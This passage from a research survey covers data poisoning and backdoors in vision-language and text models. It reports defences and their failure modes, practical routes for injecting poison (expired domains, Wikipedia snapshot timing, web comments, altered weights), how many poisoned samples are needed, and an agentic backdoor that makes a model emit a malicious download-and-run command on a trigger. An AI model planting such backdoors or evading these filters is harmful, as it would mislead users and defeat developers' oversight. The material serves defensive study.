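The models also became worse at their normal tasks, by 18.8 points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav, which is a large drop given how few clean examples the filter removed. In a separate comparison for MP-Nav, an ideal filter that removed all the poison and the same total number of examples as TraceGuard left the model with a slightly lower score (71.17, compared with 74.17 for TraceGuard). TraceGuard's choice of clean examples therefore probably did not cause the drop. The poisoned examples had plausible captions, and the model may have learned something useful from them too.

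### Poison that the filter left behind

A filter can remove most of the poisoned examples and still fail to protect the model. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% before filtering. In a separate test, removing every poisoned example lowered the rate to 1.55%. TokenSwap, which corrupts a VLM's understanding of how objects in a picture relate to each other, also kept a success rate of 39.2%.

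TraceGuard was also weak at low poison rates. It missed the poison from BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on CLIP, at all four rates tested below 5%. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could evade it too. When Li and colleagues varied the wording of one backdoor's poisoned texts, using two alternatives, TraceGuard removed only 12.67% of the poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

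TraceGuard also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixture, so a large removal doesn't show that anyone tampered with the data. None of the 19 attacks targeted preference tuning, so the results don't show whether TraceGuard could stop DPOison-VL. Filtering a developer's own data also can't remove a fault from an encoder or model that someone else has already trained.

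### Further training on clean data

Yang and colleagues also tried to repair their poisoned search model by training it further on clean captions from another dataset, Visual Genome. After 50 batches of 128 pairs, aeroplanes appeared in the top ten results for 3.2% of sheep queries, down from 93.6%. The developer needs clean data but doesn't need to know about the attack. The repair worked less well with a learning rate 100 times higher, when aeroplanes still appeared in the top five for 38.4% of sheep queries after five passes through the data.

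This repair probably worked so quickly because genuine pairs about sheep contradicted the false link. Clean photos contradict a backdoor much less directly, which may explain why BadVision's backdoor largely survived such training.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, published in October 2026, tested further training on backdoored VLMs, using two passes through 1,000 clean examples. After this training, LLaVA's captions still contained the phrase planted with TrojVLM for 96.09% of triggered images, down from 100%. On Qwen3-VL, the training reduced one backdoor's success rate in question answering from 97.46% to 0.20%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

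### Removing the directions that carry a backdoor

The researchers' own method, OrthoPurify, edits the weights directly. It needs the original published weights, the suspect weights and a few dozen clean examples, but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted text.

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from $W_{\text{pre}}$ to $W_{\text{bd}}$, a difference of $\Delta W$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simpler parts, finds the input directions to which $\Delta W$ responds most strongly. OrthoPurify compares the ten strongest directions with the ten strongest from a brief round of clean training.

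As a simpler example, suppose the vectors have three numbers, so they correspond to directions in a room, and there are two strong directions instead of ten. The changes from clean training respond to directions along the floor, and the changes from backdoored training respond to directions along a wall. The floor and wall share the line where they meet, so the angle between them in that direction is 0°, and that part of the training is probably ordinary learning. The wall's other direction points straight up, at 90° to the floor. It is suspicious because only the backdoored training uses it.

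In the real models, most of the angles were below 30°, but one was consistently above 70°. The researchers call this "direction hijacking", because the backdoor takes over a direction that training would otherwise have used for the normal task. OrthoPurify removes every direction with an angle above 50°:

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W D D^{\top}$$

The columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions. For an input vector $v$, $DD^{\top}v$ is the part of $v$ that points along them. After the repair, the weight changes made by fine-tuning no longer act on that part, although the original weights still do. In the room example, the output of those changes would not depend on how far a vector pointed upwards.

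The clean training can be very short because its main directions settle quickly. The main experiments used eight training steps and 64 clean examples. In a test against the BadNet backdoor on LLaVA, the whole repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card.

The researchers tested OrthoPurify on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B against six attacks. Four came from research on image classifiers and used as triggers a patch of noise (BadNet), a faint overlay (Blended), a slight warping of the image (WaNet) and a hidden pattern that differed between images (ISSBA). The other two were TrojVLM and VLOOD. All six planted the phrase "you have been hacked lol" by training the connector, with poison rates of 10% to 30%.

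Before repair, the phrase appeared in 81.64% to 100% of outputs for triggered images. After repair, it appeared in none of them for any of the six attacks, on either model, in captioning or question answering. The table shows how repair affected performance on ordinary images, measured by CIDEr for COCO captions and accuracy for VQAv2 answers.

| Attack | LLaVA captions | Qwen captions | LLaVA answers | Qwen answers |
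|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 121.48 → 125.85 | 70.92 → 71.59 | 76.92 → 77.47 | 84.24 → 79.95 |
| Blended | 129.98 → 131.79 | 67.86 → 69.95 | 67.84 → 65.49 | 83.56 → 86.00 |
| WaNet | 121.48 → 126.20 | 68.04 → 69.79 | 76.14 → 79.69 | 84.86 → 84.57 |
| ISSBA | 126.74 → 125.12 | 66.01 → 64.94 | 66.41 → 66.80 | 83.07 → 84.77 |
| TrojVLM | 107.66 → 130.08 | 79.20 → 74.06 | 75.42 → 76.69 | 83.72 → 81.25 |
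| VLOOD | 117.36 → 121.84 | 24.97 → 25.03 | 70.18 → 61.39 | 85.29 → 84.57 |

Most scores changed little, and many improved. The largest loss was 8.79 points, on LLaVA's answers after the VLOOD attack. VLOOD had already ruined Qwen's captions, and the repair did not restore them. The researchers also recommend OrthoPurify as a precaution for models that may be clean, but it lowered a clean LLaVA's score for answers from 71.03 to 66.93. The other three clean models they tested improved slightly.

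A control experiment supports the geometric explanation. When the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen directions from LLaVA, the attacks still succeeded 36.9% to 70.7% of the time on average.

An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay closer to the clean directions. With the usual 50° threshold, such attacks still succeeded more than 91% of the time after repair. Lowering the threshold to 20° stopped them but reduced the caption score by up to 8.5 points. The researchers advise defenders who suspect such an attack to lower the threshold while monitoring the model's ordinary performance.

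### Repairs tested mostly on fixed phrases

All six main attacks planted the same fixed phrase, so the results are strong evidence about inserted text but much weaker evidence about false answers. A further test with three different targets also used outputs chosen in advance. The test closest to false answers used BadVision, which makes a model describe triggered photos as if they showed a picture the attacker chose. OrthoPurify reduced BadVision's success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.73% on a clean model.

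The researchers did not test backdoors whose output varies with the image, such as Phantasia. They argue that the attacks they tested all need a shortcut that ignores the image's content, but a backdoor that answers a different question about the image may not use one.

They did not test Shadowcast or DPOison-VL either. A model may learn to call burgers healthy through much the same directions it uses to learn true facts about food. If so, there might be no unusual direction to remove, but only an experiment could show whether this is the case.

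### Checks that look for repeated output

An operator can also check a model's outputs, most simply by searching them for a known phrase or recurring text. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a more advanced version that needs access to the model's weights but not to the trigger.

HalluProbe gives the model 100 ordinary photos and adds heavy noise to them, so that the model has to guess more. It also boosts words that become more probable when the photo is noisy. In one example, a model with a backdoor for the word "dog" described both a skier and a tennis player as dogs. HalluProbe collects the words that appear only in these distorted descriptions and computes

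$$S = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the shares of the most common word and the next most common. If "dog" made up 8% of the collected words and the next word 2% (invented figures), $S$ would be 0.06. Guo and colleagues classify a model as backdoored if $S$ is above 0.023, a threshold they set using models they knew to be backdoored or clean. Across three models and six attacks, they classified 87.50% to 97.92% of models correctly.

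The method depends on one word standing out, so $S$ may stay small if a backdoor produces a different slogan for each photo. A list of banned phrases would also miss each new slogan. Trigger-free poison is hard to catch too, because a model that is wrong only about burgers might answer normally on 100 photos of other things, and an answer that calls a burger "healthy" contains no unusual word. Guo and colleagues' main tests covered only attacks that alter the training text, which excludes clean-label attacks such as CBV.

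Some checks examine how the model processes the photo instead of what it writes. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents CleanSight, which looks for abnormal attention patterns and removes the image parts that seem to cause them. TrojVLM was the hardest attack to stop, possibly because it leaves most of the normal caption intact and so disturbs the model's attention only slightly. When OrthoPurify's researchers tested CleanSight, it stopped BadNet completely but left TrojVLM with an 11.7% success rate, and answers took 50% longer. CleanSight doesn't rely on a repeated phrase, so it might also work on outputs that vary. It is less likely to help with Shadowcast, because an ordinary burger photo has no trigger to remove.

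Lin and colleagues, whose backdoor lets an attacker choose new captions after training, suggest running a photo through several encoders and checking whether the results agree. If one encoder led to "a boat on a lake" and another to "a burger", the operator would know something was wrong, even if the false caption was new. The researchers did not test the idea, and it would fail if the trigger misled all the encoders in the same way.

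## How poisoned examples reach training data, and how many are needed

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get it there without the developer's help, through web pages, public datasets, contributed examples or downloaded weights. The attacker would also have to supply enough of it, and most of the evidence on how much is enough comes from text-only models.

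### Buying the websites behind a dataset

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses rather than as images. LAION-400M, for instance, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures from the original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some of those websites' domain names have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can put a different picture at the old address.

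An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they answered the requests only with error messages. They also checked LAION-400M and a smaller dataset, CC3M, for signs that someone had already used this method, and found no malicious case.

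An attacker who buys a domain can change the pictures but not their captions, so they have to pick image addresses whose captions already fit the false label. To test this attack, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen photo 60% of the time.

Their other attack adds false text to Wikipedia articles just before the site takes one of its twice-monthly snapshots, which developers use as training data. The text stays in the snapshot even if editors remove it from the article, as they often do within minutes. The snapshot process visited articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, although editing limits and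 bans would lower that figure in practice.

### What dataset maintainers changed

A dataset's maintainer can protect against swapped pictures by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes with any change to the file. The downloading software then discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, including LAION-400M and CC3M. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

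Enforcing the hash check would discard many good images, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The check also misses any picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it.

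For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended taking snapshots in random order, or holding each one back while trusted editors corrected it. They estimated that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report a change to the snapshots.

Web data can also contain a backdoor that no attacker planted. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M. A popular model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, had learned it.

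### Comments, contractors and downloaded models

An attacker doesn't need to own a website to put text on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a public comment would end up in a text model's training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through a standard cleaning process. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted ones, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

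$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that 0.13% rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. That is a lot for a person but feasible for automated software. Advertisements didn't work because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. The Qwen Team rewrites image captions in a similar way, which would probably correct many dirty-label captions but leave the altered pixels of a clean-label photo in place.

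Later training stages use smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but adds that the practicality of this is less well studied. One contributor could plausibly supply enough preference data, since DPOison-VL needed about 246 pairs to make a model call red traffic lights green.

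An attacker who offers altered weights for download doesn't have to influence anyone's data, as BadVision's altered encoders showed. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, treats poisoned model files as a threat alongside poisoned datasets. Altered models are common. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from the originals, so a difference alone wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

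### 250 documents at every size tested

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

Researchers trained text models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, they increased the amount of training text with model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016%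 of the largest model's.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate.

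The likely reason, as with BadVision's backdoor, is that clean data rarely contains the trigger. However, in another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a text model into an assistant.

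### A backdoor that survived clean later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour and whether it survived later training. They trained three text models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that write computer commands, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

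The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes. They described as routine the use of a command that downloads and runs a script from a certain address whenever a file path contains the word "anthropic". When test prompts later mentioned such a path, the largest agent produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of them.

That figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contains the command. If each answer had an independent probability $p$ of containing it, the chance of at least one success would be

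$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

When $p$ is 5%, this is about 81%, so a model that rarely misbehaves can still score highly. The table shows both measures after all the clean training.

| Model size | Command in any of 32 answers | Command in a single answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 50.9% |

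Hu and colleagues argue that the first measure suits an agent, because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and a single failure is enough for the attack to succeed. The second better fits someone who asks an assistant one question about a photo. Even by that measure, the largest model failed about half the time, while models trained without poison never produced the command.

The 0.1% figure doesn't contradict the finding about 250 documents. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

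The results do show that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. In a single run with a rarer trigger, the largest agent produced the command for 20.0% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed for gibberish, it did so for only 1.4%. A prompt again counted if any of its 32 answers contained the command. The number needed evidently depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on the training that follows.

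It may also depend on whether there is a trigger. Graf and colleagues poisoned text models with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and the bias affected ordinary sentences about the companies, without a trigger. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, however, was stronger in larger models. The two studies measured different things, so they are only weak evidence that clean training removes a general bias more easily than a triggered response.

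If the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, the share of poisoned data is a more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the drop in a text model's general quality grew roughly as a power of the share of poisoned data. They did not measure how well any targeted attack worked.

### Fifty poisoned examples in a larger set

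Shadowcast's strongest results took just over 50 poisoned pairs in a tuning set of 3,500. MiniGPT-4's developers also used a set of that size for visual instruction tuning, and Lin and colleagues later used the same set. But other developers use far more data. LLaVA's developers, for example, trained its connector on nearly 600,000 captioned pictures.

Fifty examples among 3,500 are about 1.4%. Among 600,000, they are about 0.008%. If success depends on the share, an attacker would need to keep it at 1.4%, which would take

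$$\frac{50}{3{,}500} \times 600{,}000 \approx 8{,}600$$

poisoned examples. If success depends on the count, 50 would still be enough. The first view predicts that Shadowcast would have almost no effect on the larger set without far more poison, and the second predicts that it would work about as well as before.

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but their experiment differed from Shadowcast in its clean data. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, so the number of closely related clean examples did not grow with the dataset. In a larger set of photos, it probably would. If 0.2% of the pictures showed burgers (an invented figure), the small set would have 7 and the large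 one 1,200. Fifty poisoned pairs would outnumber the real burger photos in the small set, but the large set would have 24 real photos for every poisoned pair. Not every caption would mention health, but those that did would mostly contradict the poison.

Adding clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a text model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with the same special instruction. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave harmful responses to that instruction 7% of the time, about as often as before training. The rate rose to 16% when the researchers added clean examples with a normal instruction, reducing the poisoned share of the data to 20%. They suggest that the contrast taught the model to link the bad behaviour to the special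 instruction. The effect requires a trigger that is absent from the clean data, so this result gives little reason to expect the same from Shadowcast.

The three results below, from experiments on CLIP, offer some evidence about images. Each attack tried to make the model mislabel one chosen photo without using a trigger. The first two results are from Carlini and Terzis, who used the same model design for both, and the third is from Carlini and colleagues' test on LAION-400M.

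| Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| About 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

Fifteen poisoned pairs worked half as often as three, which suggests that for trigger-free poison, the amount of clean data matters as well as the number of poisoned pairs. This is not a controlled comparison, because the datasets came from different sources and the attacker in the third test couldn't write the captions.

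Neither text study appears to have a published equivalent for VLM pretraining. The fine-tuning tests in *BackdoorVLM* don't settle the dispute, because the researchers added poison to a fixed amount of clean data, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. A VLM's language model usually starts as a text model and could bring a backdoor from text pretraining, but whether the backdoor would survive training on images is also untested. A direct test for Shadowcast would take fairly little compute. Researchers could add the same 50 poisoned pairs to tuning sets of increasing size, once adding more burger photos as the set grows and once keeping their number fixed.

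## Which deployed systems would be affected

Even if fifty poisoned pairs could corrupt a model trained on a large dataset, that wouldn't show whether anyone had corrupted a product. Three claims about products are easy to confuse. The weakest is that outsiders have a way to get poison into a product, for instance because its developer trains on web pages. A stronger claim is that researchers have poisoned a similar model in a laboratory. The strongest is that someone has poisoned the product people use. A product can have an obvious route for poison and still be clean, and an attack that works on LLaVA may fail on a model with more data and better filters.

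### No confirmed case found

A search of news and web sources in October 2026 found no confirmed case of poisoning in a VLM that the public uses. This is weak evidence that no case exists, because the search was brief and poisoning is hard to confirm. A poisoned VLM's false answer to an ordinary question looks like the mistakes that clean VLMs often make. To confirm a case, someone would have to trace the answer to particular training examples or altered weights, which outsiders can't do when both are private.

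Most of the incidents that turned up concern text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news reports about AI. Its *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes attacks on language models and generative AI that had already led to false output. *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), also from the OECD, covers misleading answers and false brand recommendations produced through generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI systems will repeat it. Software wrote both assessments, so they are more useful for finding the news stories than as findings in themselves.

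ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to make AI models repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. The chatbots may have looked up those pages while answering, so the citations don't show that the propaganda had changed a model's parameters. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) also cites a case in which text seeded across the internet compromised the alignment of Grok, xAI's chatbot, but its source is a social media post.

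The closest case involving images is a backdoor that a popular OpenCLIP model learned from the CC3M dataset. But nobody seems to have planted it, and CLIP doesn't generate text.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who discuss uploading corrupted material for future models to learn from, and on artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures before posting them. These efforts show that some people want to corrupt deployed systems, but they don't show that any product has changed as a result.

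### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train the models behind these three assistants. ExecutiveGov reports that ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from publicly available information, so anyone who can publish on the web might be able to poison their training data. It doesn't say how many captioned pictures the developers collect, where they get them or how they filter them. Without those details, it is unclear whether the assistants are safe. Another large developer, the Qwen Team, does take captioned images from websites, according to its report on Qwen3-VL.

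According to TechRadar, a commercial system is much harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph because AI companies filter, clean and review their data. Filters would probably remove a lot of dirty-label poison, but they would be less reliable against clean-label poison such as Shadowcast's, which a filter based on CLIP similarity missed completely.

The attacker also has no access to a closed model's vision encoder, which Shadowcast needs, or to its full weights, which DPOison-VL needs. An attacker could make the poison with a public model and hope that it works on the closed one. Jian and Yang's poison transferred between open models, but less reliably, and it made up 2% to 5% of small datasets.

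An attack may need a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training data, and the difference matters more here than for any other product. With a billion image-text pairs (an invented figure), Shadowcast would need about 50 poisoned pairs in the first case and 14 million in the second. Souly and colleagues' experiments with text support a fixed number, but Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers thought their gibberish backdoor was unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models.

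No published experiment covered here poisoned the training data of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Vis-Poison made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give false answers, but only by showing them doctored photos from a database. Those results apply to systems that companies build on the models, even if the models' training data is clean.

Poisoning one of these assistants would expose more people than poisoning any other product in this section. The most likely harm is a false label or misleading description that only someone who knew the subject would catch. With so many users, somebody would probably notice a consistent error about burgers, but an error about one rare plant or one model of car could go unnoticed for much longer.

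### Image descriptions for blind people

Apps such as Be My Eyes and Microsoft's Seeing AI describe photos to blind users, and social networks such as Facebook generate alt text, a short description that screen-reading software speaks aloud. The risk depends on which model writes the description and what data it learned from. Neither has been checked for these products, and only the developers' own documents could confirm them. An app that sends photos to a general assistant would inherit any faults in that assistant.

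The most relevant experiment is DPOison-VL's traffic-light task, in which a poisoned model misidentified nearly all red lights as green. A blind pedestrian could get this wrong answer from an ordinary photo and would have no easy way to check it.

Backdoors would affect camera apps and alt text differently. A blind person who points a phone at a street takes a new picture, so an attacker would have to put a physical object in the scene as the trigger. Alt text describes pictures uploaded by strangers, who can add a trigger before posting. TrojVLM inserted phrases into captions of this kind, and CBV swapped "dog" for people in them. But uploading a picture might destroy a faint trigger such as BadVision's.

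An error in alt text could also go unnoticed for a long time because sighted users, who could check it against the picture, rarely read it. An inserted advertisement would sound wrong to a blind user listening to the alt text, but a fluent false description would not.

### Products built on open-weight models

A company that can't afford to train a VLM can download one and adapt it. Its product then depends on the original developer's data, whoever uploaded the copy and anyone who supplied examples for the adaptation. TechRadar suggests that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets than ChatGPT because they often use narrower datasets and have fewer security checks.

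The laboratory evidence is strongest for this group because researchers tested the same models that companies can download. Shadowcast, BackdoorVLM, CBV and DPOison-VL changed the output of models from the LLaVA, Qwen or InternVL families, although Shadowcast's results varied widely. A developer who tuned one of these models on a few thousand outside examples would come close to reproducing the experiments' conditions.

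An attack on such a model needn't cost much. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a test in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The test didn't involve answering questions about images, so it is mainly evidence about cost.

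Scanning a downloaded model for backdoors may not help either. Help Net Security reports that two of six published defences, Neural Cleanse and ABS, failed to detect the backdoor in any of BadBone's six poisoned image classifiers, because it stays inactive until a customer adapts the model. Another defence, CLP, suppressed the backdoor but left the classifier too damaged to use.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, tested whether further training on clean examples, which a company might do itself, would clean up a poisoned model. They tested two backdoors. One added a chosen text, such as a web address, to the description of any picture with the trigger. The other changed "dog" to "cat" but left the rest of the description alone.

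| Clean examples | Text added, with trigger | "Cat" for dog, with trigger | "Cat" for dog, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| 500 | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 96% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 87% | 30% |

The added text disappeared after tuning on 500 clean examples, but the false label mostly survived and also spread to pictures without a trigger. Yuan and colleagues think the model partly lost the link between the trigger and the false label. If a company tuned this model, the backdoor would be less dependable and the product would mislead ordinary users, though such frequent errors would be much easier to find. The test used only 100 pictures and one pair of animals.

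The same concern extends to models that screen other people's content: *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), a paper from November, reports backdoors in open-weight moderation models.

Users would easily notice a stray web address or an unexplained refusal, but they might miss a false label in a field where they rely on the product's expertise.

### Assistants that search a company's pictures

Products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot answer questions from an organisation's own files. Whether they search stored pictures in the way Vis-Poison requires has not been checked. If a product does, where its model came from hardly matters, because Vis-Poison works on clean models. The risk depends mainly on who can add pictures to the files. In a company, that could be an employee, a supplier who sends product photos or a customer who uploads an image with a complaint. If the company copies pictures from the web,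 it could be almost anyone.

A technician might ask an assistant which of two cables on a machine carries the power. If someone has edited the stored photo to swap the cables' colours, the assistant will probably give the wrong answer. Showing the source picture next to the answer is normally a sensible precaution, but it would make things worse in this case because the picture supports the false claim. The technician could catch the error by looking at the machine, if the difference was visible and they thought to check.

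Vis-Poison's success rates may not hold at a real company, because a manufacturer may have hundreds of genuine photos of the same machine competing with the poisoned one.

### Medical image assistants

Researchers have tested attacks on medical assistants that poison the database a clean model consults, and others that plant a backdoor in the model itself.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, poisoned the database that some medical systems search. Given a patient's scan, these systems find a similar scan in the database and pass it to a VLM along with a doctor's report on it. The VLM uses both to write a report on the new scan or answer questions about it. Their attack, M3Att, assumes that the attacker can add entries to the database and knows roughly what it contains, but can't see the model's parameters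 or the scans that doctors will submit.

The attacker therefore can't target a particular patient. But chest X-rays look much alike, so the attacker sorts sample scans into groups and, for each group, adds to the database one slightly altered scan that resembles a typical member. These poisoned entries make up less than 1% of the database. Their reports contain medically plausible falsehoods, because a model with medical knowledge tends to reject or correct obvious errors. A false report might describe viral pneumonia as fluid on the lungs, or recommend a check-up in six months instead of an urgent scan.

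The table shows how factually consistent the generated reports were for one set of chest X-rays, as judged by several language models. The figures for the poisoned database are averages over the two search models tested. The last column covers only cases where the system retrieved a poisoned entry.

| Model | No database | Clean database | Poisoned database | Poisoned entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
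| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 84.9% | 80.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 46.7% | 78.4% | 69.0% | 56.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 66.1% | 75.5% | 69.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 74.4% | 67.1% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-Med | 20.0% | 77.9% | 53.3% | 2.8% |

The four general models lost between 4 and 10 percentage points of accuracy, while LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM built from LLaVA, lost almost 25. Accuracy fell much further when a model retrieved a poisoned entry, and Claude 4.5 and LLaVA-Med then wrote less accurate reports than they did with no database. The system often retrieved poisoned entries. The table implies that roughly a third of all reports drew on one, assuming the other reports were as accurate as those from the clean database.

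Across all the tasks, which included answering questions about X-rays and classifying tissue samples, performance fell by an average of 8.78%. This modest drop measures a general loss of accuracy, not how often a report contained the specific false diagnosis the attacker had written, so it isn't comparable with Vis-Poison's success rate. The attack depended on the false reports, because accuracy recovered when the researchers kept the altered scans but restored the truthful reports. Three filters that looked for unusual images, unusual texts or mismatched pairs barely reduced how often the system retrieved a poisoned entry.

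Yuan and colleagues tested the other approach by training a VLM on 2,000 chest X-rays. When a scan contained the trigger, the model was meant to describe it normally and then tell the reader to take a certain medicine, for which they used an invented name. The trigger was a type of side marker that radiographers commonly put on X-rays. The false advice appeared for 49 of 50 scans (98%) with the trigger and for one scan (2%) without it.

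This backdoor is worrying because an everyday marker triggers it, so a hospital could set it off without an attacker present. However, the attacker has to control the model's training and get a hospital or its supplier to use the model. A radiologist would surely question advice to take an unknown drug, but the name of a real drug at the end of an accurate description might look more natural to a patient.

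An earlier study, *BAPLe* (2024), planted backdoors in medical models that connect images and text, and reported that the backdoors worked even with little data, which is normal in medicine. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis with no VLM experiments of its own, notes that specialised imaging datasets often hold only 10,000 to 50,000 images, so 250 poisoned samples could be 2.5% of the total. It lists people who label or rank a model's answers among the possible attackers.

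Neither experiment involved a product in clinical use, and the origin and training data of such products have not been checked. A doctor who examines the scan as well as the report has a fair chance of catching a gross error. M3Att's false statements are harder to catch because they concern matters on which doctors may reasonably disagree, such as how severe a finding is. A doctor who uses the assistant to save time may not examine the scan closely enough to disagree with the report.

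### Cars that ask a model what to do

Some researchers have proposed driving systems in which a VLM processes the camera image and recommends an action, such as slowing down, which conventional software carries out. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) considered an attack by a malicious VLM supplier in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, uses an ordinary object in the street as the trigger. When the object appears in the camera image, the backdoored model recommends sudden braking or acceleration.

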